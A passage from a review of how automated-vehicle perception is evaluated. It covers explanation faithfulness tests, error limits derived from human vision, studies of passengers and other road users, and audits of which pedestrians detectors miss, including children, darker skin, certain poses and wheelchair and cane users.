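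Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector affects the result more than the explanation method does. If so, a manufacturer cannot rely on a method's good record with someone else's network. But 15 detections is a small sample, and the checks themselves are open to dispute. According to the paper, guided backpropagation failed when Adebayo and colleagues introduced the checks for image classifiers, but passed when other researchers redesigned the test using images that combined several objects.

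A map can also pass this test by changing with the weights and still mark the wrong things. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they knew what the detector had learned. They placed a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on them. Moving the dot elsewhere in a test image could then make the detector report a hydrant that didn't exist, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot as the cause. This is more convincing than a map that merely looks right, but they presented only examples and an averaged map and did not report how often D-RISE found the dot. A test for driving could plant a similar clue next to pedestrians.

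### Attention maps in a research vehicle

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights alone often do not show what a decision depended on. A weight determines how much information a query takes from a position, but later layers may not use that information. The features at that position may also contain information from the surrounding area. A high weight therefore does not prove that the detection would change if the area were hidden.

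Beemelmanns and colleagues responded to this objection in May 2026 by hiding the areas. Their detector, CMT, divides the lidar scan and six camera images into 56,400 patches. They took the attention weights of confident detections, averaged them over the network's six layers and the eight parallel attention units in each layer, and scored each patch by its highest average weight for any detection. They then masked growing shares of the nuScenes data by removing lidar points and replacing pixels with the image's average colour. The table gives the area under the NDS curve, where 100 means a perfect NDS at every level of masking.

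| Map that set the order of masking | Most important areas first (lower is better) | Least important areas first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, average over layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Random order | 52.2 | 52.5 |

Masking the areas with the highest attention clearly damaged detection, so attention was a good guide here to which areas mattered. The team chose attention averaged over layers as the best compromise between the two tests, although the last layer's attention did slightly better on the first.

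The large gap between attention and random masking is limited evidence that attention is true to the detector. Road users fill only a small part of most street scenes, so any map that marked the detected objects would easily beat random masking. Grad-CAM is a harder comparison, and attention beat it by about 5 points in both tests. Another useful baseline would be a map that fills in the predicted boxes. If it did as well as attention, the attention map would add little to the object list. The team also considered D-RISE but left it out because it would have taken too long with six cameras and lidar.

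The test used one combined map for all detections in a scene, so it doesn't establish that the map for a particular pedestrian is right. The test also didn't check each sensor's share of the total attention, which the system displays. An operator might take 60% for lidar to mean that lidar contributed 60% of the evidence. Switching off one sensor at a time would show whether the detector depends on each sensor as much as its share suggests.

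The researchers also ran the detector in a research vehicle, with a dashboard display that showed detections, their uncertainty and the attention maps in real time. For simplicity, they switched off the cameras, used only two lidar sensors and retrained the network on their own recordings. This test shows that such maps can be produced fast enough for live use. It doesn't show that the maps were faithful in the vehicle, because the masking results come from the camera-and-lidar version on nuScenes. Finding out whether the display helps the person watching it requires experiments with people.

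### Why doubtful detections seem better explained

An engineer may care most about explanations for doubtful detections, such as a pedestrian the system barely recognised, but deletion scores can be badly misleading in these cases. In the invented example, map A had a deletion area of 0.20. If the original response had been 0.40 instead of 0.80, and every later value had also halved, the area would have been 0.10. The map would appear twice as faithful, although the detector relied on each region to the same degree.

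Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, found this effect in driving data. The audit used D-RISE to explain detections of 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets recorded from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. The same unmodified YOLOv8s network made all the detections. Florez-Zela cropped each image to about three times the pedestrian's width and height so that most of the masking would not fall on background.

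The next table groups the pedestrians by the detector's confidence in the full image. Detection strength is the IoU multiplied by the confidence in the cropped image before any deletion. The last column is the average deletion area divided by the average strength.

| Dataset and confidence group | Detection strength | Deletion area (lower is better) | Area divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
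| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

As confidence rises, the raw deletion area more than doubles in PIE and quadruples in JAAD, which suggests that the explanations get much worse. Dividing the area by detection strength removes most of that trend. Across individual pedestrians, deletion area and detection strength had a correlation of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. EigenCAM works quite differently from D-RISE but had a similar overall correlation of 0.74, so the trend probably comes from the deletion test rather than the explanation method.

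Raw deletion scores are therefore not comparable between confident and doubtful detections. A manufacturer who compared them might conclude that the explanations are most reliable where the detector is weakest. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that the deletion test also gives distorted results for deepfake detectors when their scores are close to the maximum, and it replaces the raw scores with ranks.

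One possible remedy is to divide by the original response, as in a deletion measure described in *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, but the ratio becomes unstable for very weak detections. If the original response is 0.02, a random change of 0.01 changes the ratio by 0.5. Florez-Zela instead compared pedestrians with similar detection strength.

The datasets still differed after this control. For detection strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, the deletion areas were 0.034 to 0.048 higher in PIE, so D-RISE's explanations were less faithful there. The weakest and strongest detections showed no clear difference. The table also suggests this gap, since the high-confidence groups have the same average strength in both datasets but different deletion areas.

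The cause is uncertain, because the pedestrians may also differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden. The audit covers only one detector. Still, it is good evidence that an explanation method tested on one dataset may not work equally well on other roads. The choice of method mattered more than the dataset. The average deletion area over all 600 pedestrians was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM.

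### Images that no camera would record

All these deletion tests can mislead because they alter images in ways the detector never saw in training. When a black patch covers a pedestrian's head, the detector's response may drop because the patch is unfamiliar, even if the head was not important. D-RISE has the same problem, since it builds its maps from masked images.

Testers can make the gaps left by removed pixels look more natural. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of explanations for vehicle AI, uses a test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise. Another test, ROAR, retrains the network on images with the highlighted areas removed, so that its training data includes such gaps. But retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different network from the one in the vehicle.

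Florez-Zela kept black patches and interpreted only the differences between methods and datasets, reasoning that the patches were the same for all. This helps if the patches affect every map equally, but they may not, because they cover one solid area for a compact map and scatter small holes across the image for a fragmented one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that such fragmentation made the gradient maps for Faster R-CNN seem more faithful in the deletion test than they were. Lidar tests are probably less affected, because real scans also contain gaps where surfaces reflect poorly. For cameras, it is sensible to repeat the test with several kinds of filling and trust a ranking only if it stays the same.

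### Explaining an object that was missed

Saliency maps usually start from a detection, so they usually can't explain why a detector missed a pedestrian. Florez-Zela first sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset, but the detector produced no matching box for 27% of them in PIE and 21% in JAAD, even with the confidence threshold at 0.001. These pedestrians had to be excluded from the audit. The tests of FFAM and EIVE likewise covered only objects that the detectors had found. The published faithfulness scores therefore leave out many of the errors that matter most for safety.

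D-RISE can help explain missed objects because it can use a labelled box as its target even if the detector never reported that box. In one image, a detector missed a backpack, but the saliency map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network had recognised useful features but lost the object at a later step, such as the one that discards overlapping boxes. An empty map would suggest that the network had never learned the relevant features. An engineer might adjust the later step in the first case and collect more training data in the second.

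Petsiuk and colleagues thought that gradient methods could not explain a missed object, because these methods need an output to start from. *DExT* (2022) gets round this by using the candidate box closest to the missed object. In one example, the network missed a motorcycle because its confidence was 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlighted the motorcycle's fuel tank and right throttle. *BSED* (2023) also uses the labelled object as its target and marks areas that counted against the correct detection.

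Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a more demanding test in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*. Their method divides the image into about 100 regions and searches for those that best support the correct detection. It succeeds if the detector finds a previously missed object when given only a limited selection of regions. Success is direct evidence that something in the hidden regions had interfered with detection, although the partly blank image is again unnatural. For missed objects, the method improved the insertion score by 37% on COCO and 64% on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes.

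Engineers can also investigate why a detector misses objects without using a saliency map. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) identifies five ways a particular component of a detector can cause a miss. The mix of causes differed significantly between standard image benchmarks and robotics data, so a diagnosis from benchmark images may not apply to a vehicle.

To explain a particular miss with a saliency map, someone must first mark the missed object, because the system has no detection to explain. A crash investigator can do that on the recording, but an operator watching a live display cannot rely on the map to reveal the miss.

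## Experiments and interviews with people inside and outside the vehicle

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps an operator or passenger, although an engineer can test whether it is faithful without showing it to anyone. Researchers also compare detectors with human eyesight and ask other drivers what it is like to share the road with an automated vehicle.

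### Requirements taken from human eyesight

Stress tests such as MultiCorrupt measure how much worse a detector gets in fog or darkness, but don't set a limit on how much worse is acceptable. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) took that limit from human vision. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

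They measured the size of a change as

Δv = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established estimate of how much of an image's visible information remains after the change. Δv ranges from 0 to 1, and the team set it to 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the image.

About 2,000 people took part through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw photographs from the ImageNet collection, either unaltered or altered in one of eight ways. Each photograph appeared for 200 ms, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers.

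The team used these answers to calculate two limits for each kind of change. Up to the first limit, people recognise cars as accurately as in the originals, so the software's accuracy must not drop either. Up to the second, people give the same answers as for the originals, right or wrong, so the software must be equally consistent. The table lists five of the eight kinds of change.

| Change | Limit for accuracy (Δv) | Limit for consistency (Δv) |
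|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

None of the 13 image-recognition networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but not every failure reflected a large drop in accuracy. Under noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The test had a margin of error of about one percentage point, so ResNet50 would have needed more than 100% accuracy on the noisy images to pass. Other drops were substantial. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, one network's accuracy fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed.

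A larger experiment supports the general finding. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared networks with 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image corruption. No network matched people across the whole range of corruption levels, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels.

A manufacturer could pass such a test by training on its distortions, without building a robust system. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a task in which people and networks sorted images into 16 categories. At a noise level where every tested network was reduced to guessing, people were still right 50 to 60% of the time. Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on it, but improved little or not at all on others. Testers should therefore keep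 some of the distortions secret from manufacturers.

The requirement also compares the software's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. In one of Hu's illustrations, ResNet50 recognises one of three original photographs and a third of the altered ones, and it meets the accuracy requirement because its accuracy did not fall. A detector would also need a minimum accuracy on ordinary images. Hu and colleagues left object detection to future work, so their results don't cover how well a system locates a car. Drivers also look at a road for longer than 200 ms and see the scene move, so they may tolerate more fog or blur than these limits suggest.

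### Human error as the pass mark

The collision formulas described earlier determine which objects a vehicle must perceive, but not how precisely. In *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, Mori (2024) looked to human perception for these precision requirements. Mori, who also led the work on SACRED, reasons that traffic law accepts human drivers, so it implicitly accepts their perception errors. The dissertation takes its error limits from published experiments.

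| Property | Human performance | Limit for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a new object | Brain responses after about 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Distance to the object's nearest point | Errors of 15 to 40% | 15% of the true distance |
| Direction | Random errors above 5° | 5° |
| Orientation | Standard deviation of about 9° | 9° |

Another rule allows only errors on the cautious side. For example, a detector may report that a car 40 m away is at 34 m, but not at 41 m.

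Mori applied the limits to three detectors on nuScenes. Even without the rule about the cautious side, each detector produced many failures that could matter for a collision:

| Detector | Failures per labelled object (lower is better) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 0.72 | 56% |
| PointPillars | 0.76 | 34% |
| FCOS3D | 0.82 | 32% |

Most of these failures were missed objects or phantom objects. The new criteria rank the three detectors in the same order as mAP, so they would not have changed the choice between them. With the extra rule, about half of all estimates of each property fail, because the detectors err in both directions.

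These figures don't show that people would do better. The cited experiments suggest that people don't typically stay within the limits, although Mori says they do. If a person's distance estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of 15%, about one in three estimates will be off by more than 15%. The obvious comparison would be to score human drivers on the same nuScenes scenes, but nobody has done this yet.

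Mori checked some of the limits with a network that predicts how people drive, as in the SURE-Val study, but added errors to the object list instead of removing objects. The 15% limit for distance passed this test, but the 5° limit for direction did not. At 40 m, a 5° error shifts a car's perceived position 3.5 m sideways, about the width of a lane, so a car in the next lane could appear directly in the ego vehicle's path. The rule about the cautious side also failed, but this is a weak reason to drop it because the network predicts ordinary rather than safe driving, and nuScenes contains no near-crashes, where overestimating distance would matter most. The time limit remains untested because nuScenes labels are 500 ms apart.

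Critics can object that a perception system should do more than match people. Human drivers hit pedestrians they didn't see in the dark, and lidar can measure distance far more accurately than the eye. An engineer who followed the human limit could accept an error of 6 m at 40 m from a sensor capable of much better. The engineer would also accept a camera that fails in sun glare where people fail, although radar might still detect the car ahead.

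Human perception may also be the wrong target, because people and planners use perceptual information differently. People judge distances poorly but keep correcting their movements as they approach, while a planner may treat a reported distance as exact. Mori doesn't penalise identity switches, because experiments show that people often overlook large changes after a brief interruption. But a planner may need a continuous history to predict an object's path, and losing that history contributed to the crash in Tempe. Human limits are therefore more useful as a minimum standard for a detector than as proof that it is good enough for a particular planner.

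### Showing passengers what the car detects

Some vehicles already display the objects around them. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tests a display that colours in what the vehicle has recognised. In two online experiments, 32 participants watched a simulated drive and 41 watched a recording of a real one. They compared visualisations and rated their trust, awareness of the situation and mental effort. Overlaying the colours on the view of the road increased awareness and kept mental effort low. But people watching a video at home are not in danger and have no vehicle to take over, so the result doesn't show that they would react better in a real emergency.

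Spoken explanations can be abstract, mentioning only an obstacle, or specific, giving details such as a cyclist crossing from the left. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) had 39 people experience both kinds in a driving simulator. Both had similar benefits for perceived safety and anxiety, but only specific explanations affected how much passengers wanted to take control.

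A second paper, *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), also with 39 participants, added errors by the perception system. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when there were few errors, but became more anxious when those explanations revealed many. Abstract explanations hid the errors, but passengers felt less safe with them.

In these experiments the explanations reflected what the system had detected, rightly or wrongly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) instead kept the driving correct and changed only the explanation. They made 27 videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long, with events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. Each of the 232 participants watched nine drives in three versions. The explanation was correct, correct about what the car was doing but wrong about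 why, or wrong about both. The researchers dropped three drives because the car had not driven perfectly.

Wrong explanations lowered comfort, willingness to rely on the car, satisfaction with the explanation and confidence in the car's driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, gives the average confidence ratings on a scale up to 10:

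| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving |
|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 |

The car drove identically in all three versions, so the lower ratings came from the explanations alone. The effect was stronger when participants thought the situation could cause harm. The size of the effect on real roads is uncertain, because participants saw the same drive three times and could easily notice that the explanations differed, whereas a passenger hears one explanation once. The participants were also young, averaging 23.6 years old, and many were students.

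### Trust and well-placed trust

A fall in confidence can be good or bad, depending on where the explanation came from. If it came from the same software that steers the car, a wrong reason could mean that the software had perceived the scene incorrectly, and a sensible passenger would become more careful. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the error would reveal little about the driving. Kaufman's experiment can't show whether the loss of confidence was justified, because the car never made a driving mistake.

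To tell them apart, an experiment must include situations that the vehicle handles well and others that it doesn't. In this invented example, passengers decide in 100 situations whether to rely on the vehicle, which handles 90 of them well.

| Display | Relied on the vehicle when it coped (of 90) | Relied on it when it did not cope (of 10) | Total reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
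| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Helps passengers spot failures | 85 | 2 | 87 | 93 |
| Only unsettles passengers | 78 | 9 | 87 | 79 |

Passengers make more correct decisions than before with one display and fewer with the other, even though both displays reduce reliance by the same amount and might score equally on a questionnaire about average trust.

The experiments by Colley, Omeiza and Kaufman mostly measured feelings and preferences, so they don't establish whether showing people perception errors helps them judge the system better. They show that it can make people less comfortable. Comfort and performance also don't always go together. Kaufman and colleagues describe a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only the reason.

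People may also miss errors in explanations. Kaufman and colleagues discuss another study, by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system even when its explanations were wrong. They suggest that driving may be different because most adults can judge it for themselves. A passenger would probably notice if the car announced a red light when the light was green, but would be less likely to notice a pedestrian missing from the screen, because that requires seeing the pedestrian on the road and then checking the display.

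Trust also changes over months of use, which a half-hour experiment can't capture. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's systems, who answered open questions about how they used the systems and how their behaviour had changed. Autopilot is the simpler system, meant mainly for motorways, and FSD Beta was then the test version of Tesla's software for city streets.

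Users described becoming complacent with Autopilot. Some let their minds wander, took their hands off the wheel or even fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to get around the check that their hands were on it. Users found FSD Beta, by contrast, stressful and tiring because they had to be ready for it to do something unsafe at any moment. The same person can therefore trust one system too much and find another exhausting to supervise.

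Interviews are good for discovering such behaviour, including actions that no ethics committee would let an experimenter provoke on a public road. They can't establish how common it is among all Tesla drivers, since early users who volunteer for an interview may be unusually enthusiastic, and people may forget or hide what they did. They also can't show how much the behaviour raises the risk of a crash, which Nordhoff and colleagues leave to future research. But the accounts fit the evidence about Uber's inattentive test operator in Tempe, and they make it doubtful that a driver will notice a rare perception failure without a timely warning.

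Remote operators have a harder task than passengers because they join a situation that is already under way and see only what the vehicle sends them. An experiment could recreate the task that Waymo's remote assistant got wrong in Austin, using many recorded school bus stops, some with flashing lights and some without. Operators would answer with or without seeing the system's guess, which would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would measure how often operators answered correctly, how long they took, and how often they accepted a wrong guess that they would have avoided on their own. The same experiment could test the dashboard display from Beemelmanns and colleagues' research vehicle. However, recordings would not reproduce the pressure of several vehicles waiting for help at once.

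### What other road users need the vehicle to notice

People outside the vehicle have no display, so they judge the vehicle by how it moves and expect it to understand their own movements. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) discusses observations that drivers and pedestrians read early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as deliberate signals. Customs also matter, since drivers usually let others merge onto a motorway in some countries but not in others.

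A perception system has to detect small movements as well as objects to respond properly. Suppose a car waiting 10 m away creeps forward at 1 m/s to show that it intends to go first. MonoDIS's average velocity error of 1.55 m/s would be enough to hide this movement. Mori's limits would not reliably catch the error, because they base the permitted speed error on human sensitivity to approaching objects, which gives a limit of about 2 m/s at 10 m. Unless the rule about the cautious side applies, a detector could report the creeping car as stationary and still pass. Limits chosen for avoiding collisions can therefore be too loose for judging who is giving way. Interpreting gestures requires another kind of output, because a correctly placed box around a police officer doesn't show whether the officer's raised hand means stop.

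Scarì and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating how automated vehicles interact with human drivers. It adds the driver's experience to the usual technical measures, and their case study used one measure from each of its four areas:

| Area | Measure in the case study |
|---|---|
| Effect on the driver | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| How the driver perceives the vehicle | Questionnaire after the drives |
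| Effort | Time spent looking at the other vehicle |
| Ability of the automated vehicle | Collisions and who merged first |

Twenty drivers, working in pairs and wearing virtual-reality headsets, practised a motorway merge ten times and then drove it 40 times each. In half of the 40 drives, the other car was automated, but the researchers told participants that they would meet only each other. An established control program, slightly adapted for the simulator, drove the automated car.

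The automated car did fairly well on the usual measures but less well on the human ones. Drivers merging from the slip road went ahead of it less often than they went ahead of a human driver, but the outcomes were similar overall. Drivers spent significantly more time looking at the automated car, whether they were merging or already on the motorway, and they reported feeling safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to predict.

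The technical result is less reassuring than Scarì and colleagues suggest. They recorded 11 collisions in 400 drives with the automated car and three in 400 drives between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, a sample of 20 drivers is too small to establish that the two conditions were equally safe. The human measures also have weaknesses. The simulator had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads, and a long look may reflect curiosity as much as effort. The question about colours may also have prompted people to remember differences. Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university.

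The framework is for evaluating controllers, the software that decides how the vehicle moves. It includes detecting and tracking people under "awareness of humans", but the case study measured neither, so applying the framework to perception is a reasonable inference. Participants complained of abrupt speed changes, which a detector with flickering boxes could also cause. Researchers could test this by running two detectors with the same controller and comparing how long drivers look at the vehicle and how safe they feel. If the results differed, perception would be the cause.

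Formulas for people's interests are a poor substitute for asking them. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used formulas for the interests of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist to score four ways of dealing with a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes too close or follows for too long. With equal weight for all three, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but the ranking changes with the weights. No cyclists took part, so we don't know whether they would agree. The method judges the planned path, but a vehicle using it would also need perception good enough to measure the gap and recognise the cyclist.

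Simulated traffic also can't show how people will behave once automated vehicles are familiar. The drivers in Scarì's experiment didn't know they were meeting one. In several other simulator and field studies that the paper reviews, people who interacted with automated vehicles followed them more closely, accepted smaller gaps or felt more comfortable, often because they expected the vehicles to be predictable. Such habits could make a late detection more dangerous, since a driver who follows closely has less time to react when the vehicle ahead brakes late. Brown and colleagues avoided the artificial setting by analysing public videos of real automated vehicles in traffic. But they studied individual encounters, and it is hard to tell from a video whether an awkward stop was caused by a missed gesture or a cautious planner. Researchers would need the vehicle's object list from the same moment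 to find out.

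## Audits of which people are detected less well

A perception system may miss some people more often than others, and benchmark scores rarely show this. Researchers therefore run audits that compare how well systems detect different groups of pedestrians.

### How an audit works

Auditors label the pedestrians in recorded images, for example as children or adults, or by skin tone. They then run existing detectors unchanged and compare each group's miss rate:

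Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

The miss rate for a group is the share of people in it that the detector fails to detect, or 1 minus recall. The difference in miss rate between groups depends on the confidence threshold, because the detections lost when the threshold is raised may fall mostly in one group. Auditors usually can't compare false positives by group, since a false positive doesn't correspond to a real person whose age or skin tone could be labelled.

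Suppose the recordings contain 950 adults and 50 children.

| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| Children | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |

The detector misses children four times as often as adults, which its overall recall of 88.5% does not show. An update that missed all 50 children but found 40 more adults would raise overall recall to 89.5%.

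### Children, skin tone and darkness

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of the detectors Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN on BDD100K, a set of American driving images. They grouped people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Their main test covered 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, all of whom appeared large enough in the images to be labeled.

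One audit compared average precision (AP) rather than miss rates. When a detection needed an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.75 to count, average AP was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. At an IoU of 0.5, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less precisely around people with darker skin. Even the larger gap is uncertain, because the researchers estimated that the small sample could put the AP for darker skin off by 17 points.

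In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit, testing eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. Four of the detectors were general-purpose, such as YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and four were specialised for pedestrians. The table gives average miss rates from the revised version of the study.

| Groups compared | Number of people | All images | Day | Night |
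|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children / adults | 591 / 19,524 | 43.9% / 23.8% | 41.3% / 18.8% | 63.2% / 37.7% |
| Women / men | 7,265 / 8,805 | 21.5% / 20.3% | 17.3% / 17.2% | 36.6% / 33.2% |
| Darker / lighter skin | 789 / 2,724 | 29.7% / 30.2% | 27.2% / 27.3% | 44.0% / 47.2% |

The gap for children is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It remained when up to 80% of the adults were removed from the test, although this doesn't make the sample of children any larger.

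The detectors missed women significantly more often than men only at night, when six of the eight showed a significant gap. On average, they missed people with lighter skin slightly more often than people with darker skin, but the difference was not significant by day or by night.

Early news reports of a large skin-tone gap are based on a superseded result. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported a gap of 7.52% between lighter and darker skin, based on the first version of the study. The revised figure is 0.44 percentage points in the opposite direction. The gap for children barely changed, from 19.62 to 20.14.

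### Newer detectors

The detectors in these two audits are now old. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including the more recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It compared pedestrians by pose and hidden body parts, not by age or skin tone. The next table gives the average increase in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

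| Pedestrian's pose or visibility | Increase in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so that gap is particularly relevant to safety. The larger version of YOLOv12 showed almost no difference between front and side views at this threshold, but its gap for leg position was 12.1 points. The leg-position gap grew from 4.6 points with no threshold to 15.7 points at a threshold of 0.75, so an audit should use the threshold the vehicle will use.

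Further training on pedestrian images reduced several gaps for the smaller YOLOv12 model, but its gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. So a manufacturer can't assume that training that helps one group will help the others.

These results show that newer detectors still have uneven miss rates, but not whether the gap for children has narrowed. Finding that out would require running current detectors on images with age labels, such as those Li and colleagues released.

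### Cameras, lidar and children

Waymo responded to the 2023 findings that its vehicles do not rely on camera images alone, according to Biometric Update's *autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. This is a reasonable objection to applying the miss rates directly to Waymo's cars, but it is weaker for Tesla's camera-only cars.

Lidar measures shape and distance instead of visible colour, so it could reduce a detection gap caused by skin tone or darkness. It is less likely to remove a gap caused by body size. A child 1.1 m tall reflects about 42% as many laser points as a 1.7 m adult with the same proportions at the same distance.

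Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, retrained detectors to recognise the rare classes in nuScenes. The standard benchmark merges children with adults and ignores strollers. When the team scored these classes separately, the lidar detector CenterPoint had an average precision of 0.1% for children and 0.1% for strollers.

CenterPoint may have detected many of the children but labeled them as adults, which counts as a miss for the child class. The result therefore doesn't mean that it overlooked almost every child. To account for this confusion, the study proposes an additional score that penalizes it less. An audit of who gets hit would be clearer if it counted a child as found whenever any box for a person matched the child. Classification still matters if the planner models children as less predictable than adults.

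Combining sensors does not by itself solve the poor detection of rare classes. In a later revision of their paper, Ma and colleagues report that CCF, a 2026 detector that uses both cameras and lidar, has an mAP of 79.8% on common classes and 9.2% on rare ones. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a shortage of training examples and add knowledge from models trained on huge collections of internet images. This greatly improved detection of rare classes, but the reported class scores are no substitute for comparing miss rates by age.

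### Wheelchair and cane users

Auditors have much less evidence about disabled pedestrians. Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators can't identify it consistently in ordinary vehicle footage. The main public dataset of people with mobility aids shows only indoor scenes, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and Kesselring, 2026) also finds that research on automated vehicles underrepresents people with reduced mobility.

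In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian. The table gives AP for the three detectors with the best overall results.

| Detector | People in self-propelled wheelchairs | Pedestrians without aids | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 72.2% | 44.1% | 8.8% |
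| Deformable DETR | 69.5% | 39.7% | 14.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2% | 36.5% | 8.7% |

Wheelchair users were among the easiest to detect. Cane users had the lowest average precision, largely because the detectors confused them with pedestrians without mobility aids. Their low score therefore doesn't show that a vehicle would miss most cane users, though the vehicle might fail to allow for their slower walking.

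The result for wheelchairs is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about vehicles already on the road. The volunteers were students without disabilities, the camera was on a 4 m pole, and the detectors were trained on the same few wheelchairs used in the test. An audit of a deployed system would need real wheelchair users, filmed from a vehicle, and a detector that had not been trained on those recordings.

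A system can detect a person and still mispredict how they will move. Moura (2022), a policy brief, describes a researcher who tested a model with images of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. A system could wrongly predict that she will move the way she is facing. DREDF's *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, from an American disability-rights organisation, mentions modelling and anecdotes of vehicles speeding up when they encounter wheelchair users. These accounts are good reasons to design a test, but they can't show how often such failures happen. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) argues that unequal treatment can also arise after detection, in vehicles that use language models to decide when to yield.

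### Which gaps remain after controlling for size and light

The detection gap between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, so darkness alone doesn't explain it. Size is a likely cause. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size.

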